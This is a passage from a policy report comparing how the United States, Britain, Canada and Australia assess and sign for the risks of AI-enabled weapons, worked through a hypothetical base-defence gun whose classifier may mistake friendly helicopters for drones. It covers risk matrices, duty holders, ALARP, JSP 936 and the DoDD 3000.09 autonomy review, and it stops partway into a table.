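One argument for the present arrangement is that the programme manager's engineers know how the trigger lock works, what the tests left out and which fixes are feasible. Another is that a manager who dislikes a risk can pay for a better camera, whereas an outside safety official without a budget could only say no, and might do so too often because that official would not be under drone attack. The Army adds an argument about accountability. In the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster*, its acquisition chief, Brent Ingraham, complains that the old process distributed accountability across many organisations. If one executive controls the budget, the schedule and the release decision, it is at least clear whom to ask after an accident.

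The objection is that a manager judged on schedule is accepting a risk to other people. A late delivery counts against the manager straight away. A helicopter with a one in 200 chance of being shot down over ten years probably won't be, and if it is, the manager may have left the job long before. The department's language adds to the pressure. Steptoe quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying in November 2025 that the Pentagon must "increase acquisition risk to decrease operational risk". Hegseth was talking about buying imperfect equipment sooner, which would be worth losing more money on failed projects, but a programme office could easily take his words as encouragement to tolerate hazards too. In its strategy, the Department of War also promises training to challenge "entrenched risk-averse behaviors".

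The levels of authority and the user representative's veto answer much of this objection for High risks. A service's acquisition executive oversees many programmes and has less to lose if one of them is late, and a user of equal standing has to agree. The protection is weakest for Medium risks, which include fatal mishaps that the team has rated Improbable. The programme manager accepts these risks without any user's formal agreement, and the team that rates them works for the manager. An optimistic estimate can turn a High risk into a Medium one, which a manager under pressure then has the authority to accept.

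This suggests that rating a risk requires more independence than accepting it. Buyers could keep the power to accept risks, along with the money to reduce them, while engineers who did not report to them set or confirm the risk level. This would take little time for a hazard far from any boundary between risk levels. For the gun, someone with no stake in the delivery date would have checked the 99 per cent figure for the trigger lock. The 2025 strategy moves away from such independence by giving portfolio executives direct supervision of their testers and systems engineers.

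## Who may accept operational risk?

In the United States, commanders accept operational risk, and the Army's major commands each publish their own rules on who may accept which risks. Acquisition officials accept the base-defence gun's technical risks before it reaches its unit. The base commander then decides whether to use it on a given night.

The method comes from the U.S. Army manual *Risk Management* (ATP 5-19, 2021). Staff officers identify and assess the hazards, then develop controls, the Army's word for mitigations. The commander decides whether to accept the risk that would remain. The unit then puts the controls into effect, and its leaders supervise them and evaluate the results. If there is time, the staff record all this on a standard worksheet, DD Form 2977. In the middle of an operation, a soldier may have time only for a quick mental or spoken assessment.

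To find hazards, the staff consider the mission, the enemy, terrain and weather, troops and equipment, the time available and civilians. For the gun, they might identify fog, a tired crew and a village beyond the perimeter. The U.S. Army treats the conditions an enemy creates as hazards, whereas the engineers' technical standard deals mostly with harm that the equipment could do by accident. The Army's worksheet can therefore list both a drone attack and a friendly helicopter.

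### What "high" means to a commander

Commanders also combine severity with probability, but their matrix has an "extremely high" level. The current matrix is in *The Army Safety and Occupational Health Program* (2023), a U.S. Army regulation.

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
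| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

High is the worst level in the technical system but the second worst in the Army's. A commander who hears that engineers rated the gun High could easily think there is a level above it. If we match the two matrices level by level from the top, the Army's is one level milder in seven of the 20 cells and never harsher. This comparison is rough because the two systems define their probability words differently.

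The Army's scale for commanders and the technical standard also define severity differently. A death is Catastrophic in both, but the commander's scale also counts mission failure or the loss of a unit's readiness as Catastrophic. The Army's threshold for a Catastrophic financial loss is $2.5 million, compared with $10 million in the technical standard. The loss of a $3 million radar would therefore be Catastrophic on the commander's worksheet but Critical in the programme's database.

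The biggest difference is in exposure, since a technical rating often covers the life of an item, while a commander's rating covers a mission. Suppose that forty friendly helicopters will carry wounded soldiers past the gun tonight. As before, the classifier labels one pass in 1,000 as a drone, the soldier misses one such error in 20, and the trigger lock stops 99 per cent of the resulting shots. The base has opened the no-fly corridor for the night.

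The staff first rate the hazard without controls. If nobody checked the labels and the gun had no lock, it would fire on about one pass in 1,000. ATP 5-19 uses the same figure, one harmful event in about 1,000 exposures, to illustrate Likely, so the initial risk is extremely high. With both controls, the chance of a shooting tonight is

40 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 × 1/100 = 0.00002,

or one in 50,000. The staff now have to choose a word for that. The manual gives fratricide (the unintentional killing or wounding of friendly or neutral people) as an example of an Occasional event, which would make the risk High. It describes Seldom events as ones where several things must usually go wrong at once. That fits the gun well and also gives High. But an officer could reasonably call one chance in 50,000 Unlikely, and then the risk is Medium and someone more junior may sign.

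With the lock but no corridor, the same gun has a technical rating of High over ten years and 10,000 passes. The rating for one night can still be Medium, so a base could use the gun every night for years and never record anything worse than Medium.

Commanders have one advantage over engineers in that they rate the risk of the mission as a whole. The overall risk level must be at least as high as the worst single hazard's, and the commander may raise it if many lesser hazards add up. The technical method has no such step. The U.S. Army also tells soldiers to trust competence and experience over any code from the matrix.

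### Who signs, and for how long

The 2023 regulation requires the commanders of the Army's major commands to publish who may accept risk, and lets them decide which ranks may do so. It took its risk management process partly from an older pamphlet, DA PAM 385-30, which garrisons (the organisations that run bases) still cite. *U.S. Army Garrison (USAG) Italy Risk Management Policy* (2025) bases who may sign for a risk on both its level and how long it will last.

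| Risk level | Under 1 month | 1–12 months | 1–5 years | Over 5 years or permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely high | Regional executive | Head of Installation Management Command | Commanding general, Army headquarters | Commanding general, Army headquarters |
| High | Garrison commander | Regional executive | Head of Installation Management Command | Head of Installation Management Command |
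| Medium | Lieutenant colonel or equivalent | Garrison commander or deputy | Regional executive | Regional executive |
| Low | Captain or equivalent | Lieutenant colonel or equivalent | Garrison commander | Garrison commander |

The regional executive is a senior civilian in the European branch of Installation Management Command, which runs Army bases. The table covers only the garrison's own work, such as holiday festivals. An air-defence unit stationed there would follow its own chain of command, whose table might be quite different. If the garrison's table did apply to the gun, a lieutenant colonel could accept a Medium risk tonight, but the garrison commander, a colonel, would have to accept a High one. The regional executive would have to accept the risk of keeping the gun on for six months at High.

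Other garrisons do not include duration in their rules on who may accept a risk. U.S. Army Garrison Fort Jackson's *Commander's Risk Management and Risk Acceptance Authority* (2025) lets the commanding general of the training centre accept extremely high risks, the garrison commander high risks, directors moderate risks and division chiefs low risks. U.S. Army Garrison Fort Huachuca also lets its garrison commander accept risks up to high and reserves the top level for the senior commander. A colonel at Fort Jackson may therefore accept a high risk with no stated time limit, while the colonel in Italy needs approval from a higher authority after a month.

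The Italian rule seems better for equipment like the gun, because the chance of a shooting grows with every night of use. But the policy has no rule on renewals, so a colonel could sign twelve one-month acceptances in a row without ever involving the regional executive.

A decision can also move up the chain because of a commander's risk tolerance, the level of risk the commander is willing to accept. Commanders must tell their subordinates what that level is, and if the available controls can't bring a risk within it, the subordinate must pass the decision to the next level. The U.S. Army adds that whoever approves a risk should have the resources to put the controls in place, and Fort Huachuca also treats control of those resources as an important factor in choosing who accepts the risk. In the gun's case, a base commander can close the corridor or double the watch, and a general can send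 another air-defence unit, but neither controls the programme's budget for a better camera. Moving the decision up the chain of command may therefore never bring it to anyone who can pay for the permanent fix.

Under the doctrine, risk acceptances lapse mainly when circumstances change. If the task, the resources or the surroundings change, the unit must reassess the risk and replace the old assessment if it no longer fits. If fog comes in at midnight, the evening's assessment of the gun may be out of date, whatever date is on the form. Acceptance also depends on the controls being in place. Fort Jackson has its officials sign the worksheet after the unit has implemented the controls, based on the remaining risk.

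### Risk to mission and risk to force

Commanders divide risks into the two kinds Shanahan described: risk to mission (the task fails) and risk to force (their own or allied personnel are harmed). One U.S. Army article for staff officers recommends labelling each risk as one or the other and giving each kind an overall level from low to extremely high. It notes that placing a hazard on the risk matrix is subjective.

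The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, use the same two terms in their risk manual, CJCSM 3105.01, for choices on a much larger scale. NDU Press (2023), the National Defense University's publisher, describes how the armed forces use the joint method to set priorities across regions and over time. The background includes questions such as whether to hold back resources for Taiwan that Ukraine could use now.

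The base commander might weigh the two as in this example, which uses invented numbers. Intelligence officers put the chance of a drone attack tonight at one in ten. The gun would defeat half of such attacks. A successful attack would kill three people and close the runway for a day. The base's mission is to keep the runway open.

Turning the gun on cuts the chance of losing the runway from 10 to 5 per cent and the expected number of deaths from 0.3 to 0.15. The commander has to weigh this against a one in 50,000 chance of shooting down a helicopter. If the helicopter carries four people, that adds 0.00008 expected deaths. Counting only lives, the gun should stay on unless the chance of an attack is below about one in 19,000.

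In this case the two kinds of risk favor the same choice, and either choice carries some risk to force. They would conflict if the runway could wait and everyone on the base was in a shelter. Then the gun would protect mainly the mission, and the helicopter crews would bear the risk.

The Army doesn't require this arithmetic, only that the potential benefit outweigh the potential loss. It also forbids unnecessary risk, which includes any risk that doesn't contribute meaningfully to the mission. If the helicopters could land on the far side of the base without delaying treatment for the wounded, the commander should move them, even though the calculated benefit of switching the gun on already outweighs the calculated loss.

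The matrix is little help with this choice because the risk to mission is extremely high with the gun on or off. Losing the runway would be mission failure, so the severity is Catastrophic. The manual illustrates Frequent with one event in about 500 exposures, and if each night is an exposure, both 5 and 10 per cent are far above that. A commander who looked only at the risk levels would not see that the gun halves the risk. Read literally, the doctrine would require a senior signature for either choice, and the gun might stay off while the commander waited for it. Whether the expected benefit can justify accepting an extremely high risk is a separate question.

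Some strategists would drop the terms "risk to mission" and "risk to force." The Strategy Bridge's *Risk Hindered Decision Making*, which criticised an earlier edition of the joint manual, calls them legacy terms or fallacies and would keep only the advice "Accept no unnecessary risk." Its criticism concerns national strategy, where the mission may be hard to define. At the base, the mission is clear, and the terms at least remind a commander that leaving a weapon off can also get people killed.

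### What reaches the commander

The engineers' knowledge of the gun is recorded in the programme's hazard tracking system. ATP 5-19 lists sources for identifying hazards, including experienced people, regulations, manuals, accident data, war games and reviews of past operations, and sources for choosing controls, including safety records and the Army's lessons-learned centre. Neither list mentions a programme's hazard tracking system or its signed risk acceptances. The base commander probably learns about accepted technical risks from the operator's manual, the crew's training and any safety warnings from the programme office. A user representative agreed to the risk on behalf of units like this one, but may never have spoken to anyone at the base.

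Suppose the manual warns that the gun may misidentify friendly helicopters and that the crew must keep the trigger lock on. The warning is accurate, but it leaves out the lock's failure rate, the date for the better camera, and the traffic and no-fly corridor that a programme executive officer assumed when accepting the risk. A commander who knows none of this could open the corridor without realising that the officer had relied on it.

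The Army's worksheet could prevent this loss. It must show at least what each control is, who is responsible for it and how they will carry it out. If the programme listed keeping the corridor closed as a control on the worksheet and sent the worksheet with the gun, the base would have a named person responsible for keeping it closed, and that person would know whom to warn before opening it.

Information also has to travel back from the unit. The unit can count how many helicopters pass and how often the soldier corrects the classifier, both of which the engineers had to guess. Under the doctrine, units share what they learn through briefings, reports and lessons learned. These may not reach the programme office, the only office that could revise the technical rating.

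All this depends on units doing the work, and there is some doubt that they do. An article published by the U.S. Army argues that the Army's risk management process doesn't work effectively in planning, and suggests that the cause may be a single weak point in the unit or a lack of education. The Navy has cancelled an instruction that required commands to appoint operational risk managers and train people every year, according to Naval Safety Command's *Risk Management Guide 2026* (2026). It wants risk management to be everyone's daily habit. That may suit familiar dangers such as wet decks, but somebody still has to ask a programme office what it assumed about a classifier, and a shared habit is unlikely to lead anyone to do that.

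### Using the gun outside its limits

The trigger lock breaks at dusk, with the attack still likely and the forty helicopters still coming. Without the lock, the chance that the gun shoots one down tonight rises from one in 50,000 to one in 500, or 0.008 expected deaths. The gun would still prevent an expected 0.15 deaths, so on these figures a commander has good reason to use it without the lock.

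The commander may lack the authority to accept this risk. ATP 5-19 gives commanders wide power to accept risk in operations, but law, regulations, instructions and policies take precedence over it. Acquisition officials accepted the risk of a gun with a working lock. Without a working lock, the gun is a different configuration with a higher risk, and someone with the right authority must accept that risk before anyone is exposed to it. The commander's signature on a worksheet covers the decision to fight tonight, but it probably doesn't replace the missing technical acceptance, which at this level of risk would have to come from the service's top acquisition official.

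There may be no quick way to get approval. For comparison, a unit that wants to waive part of the Army's 2023 safety regulation must submit a request through its higher headquarters, with a full analysis of the expected benefits and a review by its senior legal officer. No base could finish that by dark, so a commander who expected an attack would quite possibly use the gun and answer for it afterwards.

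It would help if the manual showed which limits an officer on the spot may set aside. The U.S. Air Force (2026) does something similar in its risk management instruction, which puts a tier number beside each unit-level requirement to show who may waive it. For the gun, the programme could let a base commander approve a longer crew shift but require the acquisition executive's approval for any use without the lock, and provide a telephone number, answered at night, for requesting it.

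Other limits are harder to notice. If the developer never tested the classifier over snow, a commander who moves the gun from the desert to a snowy coast may be relying on a technical acceptance that no longer means much, even though the move looks like an ordinary operational decision.

### What a commander needs to know about a classifier

CSET advises limiting when and where such software is used. A commander can do this only if someone explains where the developer tested it, in what weather and against which aircraft. Because an average error rate can hide poor performance in particular conditions, the commander needs separate figures for each, such as for each type of helicopter in fog. The commander also needs to know which version of the classifier those figures describe, and whether the soldier gets any sign that an object in view is unlike the classifier's training data.

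The Army usually draws on accident data, among other sources, but there will be little of it for a classifier that arrived last month. The estimate most worth questioning may be that the soldier misses one error in 20. With 1,000 friendly passes a year, the whole crew will see only about one helicopter labelled as a drone in that time. In a trial, operators would probably see dozens of such errors in a few days, and they would be expecting them. The U.S. Army warns that people neglect controls they have used for a long time without an incident. If the soldier on duty misses half of the errors instead of one in 20, the risk for a night with forty passes and a working lock rises from one in 50,000 to one in 5,000.

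A commander can address this without redesigning the system. The Army already suggests that air-defence crews take refresher training in identifying friendly vehicles and practise recognising aircraft silhouettes. With the gun unloaded, the unit could also play recordings of mislabelled helicopters on the soldier's screen at unannounced times and count how many the soldier catches. The programme office would want that count too.

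## How do Britain, Canada and Australia divide the two powers?

For military aircraft, Britain makes a named senior operator personally responsible in law for risk to life, and that person may refuse a risk. Canada separates engineers from operators, much as the United States does, but has both work on the same record when a fault could endanger a flight. Australia has published principles for military AI but has not settled what standard a commander must meet when relying on it.

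Much of the British and Canadian practice applies only to aircraft. It would cover an interceptor drone but not the base-defence gun, even if the drone had the same classifier and trigger lock, did the same job, and mistook friendly helicopters for targets at the same rate.

### Nimrod and the duty holders

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Investigators cut short their work at the crash site because enemy forces were nearby, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, according to the official summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

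Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, reviewed the wider causes for the government. His report of October 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, the documented argument that it was safe to fly, had missed the key dangers. That December the defence secretary told the House of Commons that the ministry would respond with a military aviation authority and changes to the management of airworthiness, as UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records. In *Nimrod Review*, a short statement issued the same day, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including an entirely new structure of duty holders. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* shows that he had also wanted a single regulator for all three services and for the organisation that buys their equipment.

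A duty holder is a named person who is legally and personally responsible for risk to life in an activity. *RA 1020*, a rule from the new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, creates three levels of duty holder. The head of each service is automatically its senior duty holder and appoints the others by name. An operating duty holder is a two-star officer (a major general or equivalent) who owns the safety case for each aircraft type in their area. A delivery duty holder is usually the officer of about colonel's rank who commands an air station. The regulator must endorse appointments to the two lower levels. Candidates for these need experience of supervising flying, a condition taken from Haddon-Cave's review.

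Duty holders answer to the defence secretary through a chain that runs alongside the ordinary chain of command. Other commanders may not direct or try to influence their safety decisions. If a budget decision would make flying less safe and the duty holder objects, a named person of at least two-star rank must take responsibility for overruling the objection. Even then, the duty holder does not have to accept the resulting risk. The Military Aviation Authority says duty holders "ultimately determine for themselves" how much risk they will accept, and should stop routine flying if they cannot show that the risks are low enough.

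This right goes further than the American user representative's veto, which covers only Serious and High risks. The duty of care is also wider, extending to the public and to anyone temporarily involved in the flying. But civilians who live near a British base still have no say of their own. They rely on an officer's conscience and fear of being taken to court, and that officer also wants the aircraft to fly.

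### Which duty holder owns which risk

British military aviation uses a matrix with four levels of severity and four of likelihood, because Haddon-Cave recommended a matrix no larger than that. Under Issue 8 of the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1210*, a mishap is Catastrophic if it kills at least three defence employees taking part in the activity, or one member of the public. It is Critical if it kills one or two such employees. The US standard puts every death in its top category.

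In Britain, the senior duty holder owns Very High risks, the operating duty holder owns High and Medium risks, and the delivery duty holder owns Low risks. The senior duty holder also owns any risk that could provoke a political outcry, whatever its level, and the defence secretary should hear about it before the senior duty holder accepts it. The risk of a British drone shooting down a British helicopter carrying wounded soldiers might well be one of these.

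Without its trigger lock, the interceptor has an expected 0.5 shootings over ten years, or about a 40 per cent chance of at least one. Shooting a helicopter with four people aboard is a Catastrophic mishap. On the British scale, Remote means likely to happen at least once in ten years and Improbable means unlikely to happen in that time, so the risk is High or Medium depending on how the team reads "likely". The risk is Medium with the lock and stays Medium when the no-fly corridor is added, although the expected number of shootings has fallen a thousandfold. The operating duty holder owns the risk in every case.

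The British matrix therefore shows even less of the difference between these designs than the American one does. But this does less harm, because a risk's position in the matrix does not determine whether anyone should accept it. The duty holder has to argue separately for accepting the risk, so a programme cannot make a signature easier to get by buying the corridor before the lock.

Duty holders change jobs, as American programme managers do, but each new duty holder should review every existing risk that could credibly kill someone and be personally content with it.

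### As low as reasonably practicable

In the separate argument, the duty holder must show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and then that it is tolerable.

Equipment makers work to a related standard, Defence Standard 00-056. The Military Aviation Authority's *RA 5011* requires aircraft design organisations to write their safety plans in accordance with it. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) quotes the standard's definition of "safe" as "freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm". A safe product may therefore carry some risk, but that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). People may stop reducing it only when the money, time or trouble of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Issue 9 of the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1210* keeps this test.

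Some invented figures show how demanding it is. A better sensor would prevent nine in ten of the shootings that the interceptor's lock lets through, which is 0.0045 shootings over ten years. With four people in each helicopter, that saves an expected 0.018 lives. If analysts value preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is

0.018 × £2,000,000 = £36,000,

leaving aside the helicopter itself. The sensor costs £100,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. But if the duty holder treats a cost as grossly disproportionate only above five times the benefit, the limit is £180,000 and the drone gets the sensor. An American programme could turn it down on cost. If the sensor cost £1 million, the British duty holder could refuse it as well, but would have to record why.

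The factor of five is an assumption, and the Military Aviation Authority says only that the factor should be larger for higher risks. Duty holders are also not allowed to settle the matter by calculation alone. They can also rely on recognised good practice or professional judgement, but good practice is only a minimum, and there may be little of it for a new kind of classifier.

Once a risk is ALARP, the duty holder decides whether the remaining risk is tolerable by weighing it against the expected benefit. An urgent operation may justify a risk that a training flight would not. Only a court can settle whether the duty holder was right, and only after an accident, so the regulator tells risk owners to consider how their decision would look then.

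### The engineer's part

The type airworthiness authority is a senior engineer in the team that buys and supports the aircraft. The 2021 version of the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1015* makes this engineer personally accountable for the aircraft's design throughout its life. They approve design changes, although they may let an approved design company handle minor ones. They must also tell the duty holder when the airworthiness risk changes, and they use data from service to check the designers' assumptions about usage and failure rates. For the interceptor, they might count how often the lock fails.

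In Britain, the engineer's safety assessment needs an independent audit and goes into the duty holder's safety case. The duty holder, the operator who accepts the risk, therefore owns the document that contains the engineers' findings, unlike an American base commander.

The weakness is that duty holders also answer for work they don't control. In June 2015 the regulator tried to shift their accountability towards safe operation and away from airworthiness and maintenance. The Military Aviation Authority's *Notification of Authorized Amendment (MAA-NAA-15/26)* (2015) explained that duty holders had no authority over the standards of that work. Within weeks the regulator restored the old text because, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Notification of Authorized Amendment* (2015), the change had been made without appropriate consultation. That reason was procedural and didn't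 address the objection about authority. Duty holders remain accountable for maintenance and continuing airworthiness today.

### When a British commander goes beyond the limits

When Britain sends aircraft on an operation, an operational commander decides how to use them. The duty holder remains responsible for the risks of flying within a declared envelope, which includes the aircraft's approved roles, its technical limits and the training of its crews. The operational chain of command deals with the danger from enemy fire.

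Suppose that the interceptor's trigger lock breaks at dusk, as the gun's did. If there is time, the commander consults the duty holder, who may decide that flying without the lock is still ALARP and tolerable, widen the envelope and own the extra risk. If the duty holder won't, the commander may accept the risk instead but must record the reasons. In an emergency, the commander can act first and justify it afterwards. The Military Aviation Authority considers 72 hours the longest reasonable period for such an excursion, except in the most exceptional circumstances.

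The British rule moves the risk from one named person to another, which fills the gap in American doctrine. A duty holder can refuse to own a risk and can take a serious disagreement as far as the Chief of the Defence Staff, but cannot stop the commander from flying.

### Who signs for AI in Britain

British AI projects need another approval, which covers both the gun and the drone. The ministry's directive, usually called JSP 936, applies to AI across defence, from weapons to personnel software. Each use of AI gets an "ethical risk" rating based on impact and likelihood. Ethical risk includes physical harm, discrimination and unreliable performance, so the danger to the helicopters would count.

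A project's rating determines who approves it. Critical cases, and apparently Severe ones, go to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the Ministry of Defence's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major cases go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Moderate and Minor cases stay with the organisation running the project, such as the Army. The ministry gives special attention to AI in weapons and to novel or contentious uses. Teams must refer these to its central AI policy unit if the ethical risk is high enough that someone at the top of the department needs to own it.

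Each major organisation must also have a Responsible AI Senior Officer. All had appointed one by 2025, according to UK Defence Journal. When a system passes from development into use, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. This acceptance is the closest JSP 936 comes to a formal sign-off on AI risk, but it does not replace the duty holder's. The ministry's existing rules on risk and safety still apply, and JSP 936 does not give the AI officer personal legal responsibility like the duty holder's.

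The ministry does not want the operator or duty holder to carry all the blame for what an AI system does. Others must answer for their own contributions, such as the correctness of the training data. But the ministry has not prescribed the roles below the senior officer, because projects vary too much. A training case in AI Knowledge Tree's *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, produced with the ministry's research laboratory, shows how this might work. A commander orders a strike on the advice of an AI system that used flawed data about where civilians were. In the case, the developers and the military organisation share responsibility, but the commander remains "ultimately accountable". The case is teaching material with no legal force, but it is probably a fair guide to what a British commander should expect.

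JSP 936 shares a weakness with the American system, because the level of approval depends on the residual risk, assessed as if the mitigations were in place and working as intended. A team that trusts its trigger lock may therefore rate the gun Moderate and keep the decision within the Army, while a more sceptical team would refer the decision to the centre. AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936* notes that the toolkit for these assessments is not public, so outsiders cannot check where the boundary between Army and central approval lies.

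The ministry called the directive an "aiming point" in November 2024 because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Its Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon has described. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. An Australian Army article still cited the November 2024 version in 2026.

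### Canada's two authorities and their record

Canada's defence minister set up the military airworthiness programme in 1998 to help meet obligations under the Aeronautics Act, according to the Department of National Defence's *Airworthiness Investigation Manual* (2009). The programme has two authorities. The technical authority regulates design, manufacture and maintenance, and decides whether a product is airworthy before it enters service. The operational authority covers how crews fly it. The department's *Technical Airworthiness Manual* has a chapter on risk management, and the rules and standards in it are legally enforceable.

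When someone finds a hazard that neither the design nor normal procedures deal with, Canada's technical and operational authorities use a Record of Airworthiness Risk Management to decide how to handle it. *The RARM and ORAT for RCAF Cyber Mission Assurance* (Scholes, 2021), a paper for the Canadian Forces College, explains the process. An engineering officer or civilian engineer usually drafts the record, which sets out the threat, its probability and severity, the resulting risk index and the possible mitigations. A person authorised by the technical authority makes a recommendation. A person assigned by the operational authority, who varies with the level of risk, then accepts the risk, the plan for reducing it, or both. If the risk is low enough to count as acceptable, the operational authority does not need to approve it.

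A central engineering office checks that teams meet the record's deadlines and have rated the risk correctly. This is close to the outside check on ratings that American programmes could use, but the office isn't fully independent, because it belongs to the same equipment division as the engineers who usually draft the record.

The process covers only the safety of flight. In Scholes's example, a cyberattack on a flight-control computer would need an airworthiness record, but an attack on a guided bomb would not, if the aircraft could still fly safely. The risk to the bomb would instead be assessed with the Operational Risk Assessment Tool, which has much looser rules. As of 2021, engineers did not have to take part, and there was no established training or deadlines. Each commander had to work out whether they had the authority to accept the risk. Scholes wanted the air force to specify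 by post or rank who had that authority. These are one officer's views, and the rules may have changed since.

The interceptor's worst hazard, an attack on a friendly helicopter, would probably get the weaker treatment, because the drone may be flying perfectly and the fault would then lie in its mission equipment. Canada once had a separate record for operational risks of this kind, modelled on its airworthiness record, but withdrew it in 2014 because officials decided that mission equipment did not belong in the airworthiness programme.

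When Canadian aircraft join an operation, the commander who receives them takes over the power to accept operational risk, but the original airworthiness authorities keep control of airworthiness decisions. Unlike the British duty holder, these authorities therefore have no obvious way to pass a flight-safety risk to the commander who wants to take it.

It is unclear whether Canada has formally brought AI systems under this scheme. Scholes does not discuss AI, but considers both processes general enough to handle cyber threats, even though neither process mentions them specifically. By the same reasoning, a neural network that flies a drone would fall under the airworthiness record, and a network that chooses the drone's targets would fall under the operational tool. The gun might need neither because it does not fly.

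### Australia's policy and its critics

Australia's Department of Defence published its AI policy in March 2026. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, the policy requires any use of AI to be lawful, to follow values-based principles and to have proportionate controls. Lawfulness includes the legal review of new weapons that the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol requires.

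The article calls this the right policy but objects that it does not define the standard a commander must meet. In its example, an Australian officer has 90 seconds to authorise a strike at 2.47 in the morning. An ally's AI system has recommended the target with a confidence of 0.94, and the officer has never met any of the people who prepared the intelligence. The legal adviser has 30 seconds to speak. The officer has to ask whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies, and no published Australian procedure answers this.

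The scenario is about deliberate attack, so a wrong decision there is more serious than an equipment accident. But a commander who relies on the gun's label has much the same problem, since someone has to decide how far to trust the label and when a second person must agree. The article in The Cove proposes that Defence publish a standard for each combination of targeting phase, speed and role of the AI. Until then, units could require a second authority for strikes above a set threshold, or have the operator read out the model's identity and confidence before the commander decides. The article also reminds officers that they "can say no", but this depends on an officer's courage, whereas Britain has a procedure to support a duty holder who refuses.

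In Australia, the Work Health and Safety Act 2011 covers part of the problem. It applies to the armed forces and requires Defence to protect its workers, and others affected by their work, so far as is reasonably practicable. Defence may consider cost only after assessing the risk and the ways to reduce it, and the test is again whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Senior officers have a personal duty of due diligence. The Chief of the Defence Force can exempt particular activities from parts of the Act for the sake of national defence.

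For aircraft, the Defence Aviation Safety Authority's *Safety Risk Management Process* describes how to identify ways to reduce a risk, for example by consulting the people who do the job and analysing earlier safety events. For the gun, this would mean asking the soldier at the screen which labels look wrong. The answers might lead to a better camera, but an officer with 90 seconds would still not know whether to believe the label.

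### The four countries compared

The British and Canadian rows in this table describe aircraft. The American row covers weapons more generally.

| Country | Who rates the risk | Who accepts it | Who can refuse | Is the responsibility personal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Programme team for technical risk; commander's staff for operational risk | Acquisition officials; commanders | The person asked to sign, and the user representative for Serious or High technical risks | A named official signs, in an official capacity |
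| Britain | Duty holder, with the type airworthiness authority's assessment | Duty holder, or the operational commander outside the envelope | Duty holder, though the commander may take the risk instead | Yes, in law |
| Canada | Engineers and operational staff for airworthiness; commander's team for operational risk | Person assigned by the operational authority; operational commander | The person asked to approve | Authorised people sign, in an official capacity |
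| Australia | The AI policy sets no operational standard | The AI policy sets no operational standard | A commander may decline, without a set procedure | Senior officers have a personal duty under safety law |

These differences would matter at a shared base. Suppose the American gun protects a runway used by British helicopters. An American acquisition official has accepted the risk that it will shoot one down, but a British duty holder is still legally responsible for the crews and must ensure that they have a safe operating environment, even at a foreign airfield. The American official's decision does not oblige the duty holder to accept that risk. To decide whether the helicopters should keep flying there, the duty holder would need the classifier's error rate, the lock's failure rate and the rules for the corridor, all of which are in an American programme's database.

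## What further approval does an autonomous weapon need?

An American weapon that chooses and attacks targets by itself may need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before development and again before forces use it, in addition to the safety signatures. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons that dates from 2012, sets the rules for this review. The directive doesn't ban any weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official whose office receives requests for review, told reporters in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, he also described that month's revision as relatively minor.

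The base-defence gun doesn't need the review as long as the soldier decides when to fire. It probably wouldn't need the review even if it fired without the soldier's decision.

### Which weapons need the review

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find, track and rank possible targets before the operator chooses. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review.

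Some autonomous weapons are exempt too. Weapons that an operator supervises and can stop are exempt if they defend a base or a crewed vehicle or ship against sudden or massed attacks. They are also exempt if they protect unmanned vehicles and vessels on deployment. In both cases the targets must be materiel, meaning equipment and not people. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, presumably including jamming, are exempt as well.

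| Version of the gun | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A soldier decides on every shot | No |
| The gun fires at drones by itself, and a soldier watches and can stop it | No |
| The same gun, with nobody able to stop it | Yes |
| A supervised gun that also selects people at the perimeter fence as targets | Yes |
| A supervised gun on a truck that hunts drones far from anything it defends | Probably |
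| An unattended jammer that only cuts drones' radio links | No |

A gun with both kinds of mode counts as autonomous, even if its crew normally leaves it in the mode where the soldier decides.

The second version of the gun is much more dangerous to helicopters than the first. Even with the trigger lock and the no-fly corridor, if the soldier never reacts in time, the expected number of shootings over ten years rises from 0.0005 to 0.01, and the risk rises from Serious to High. The gun would still be exempt from the senior review, because the exemption depends on the weapon's intended targets, which in this case are drones.

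The directive doesn't name the official who decides whether a weapon is exempt, and Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the department to clarify this. Acquisition rules should require programmes to document the decision before development and again before fielding. A service that is unsure whether a weapon is exempt can ask a Pentagon working group for advice.

### What the officials check

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the weapon in both rounds. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. All three must approve. The working group that supports them has members from their offices, the Joint Staff, the department's lawyers, its AI office and its operational test office.

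| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
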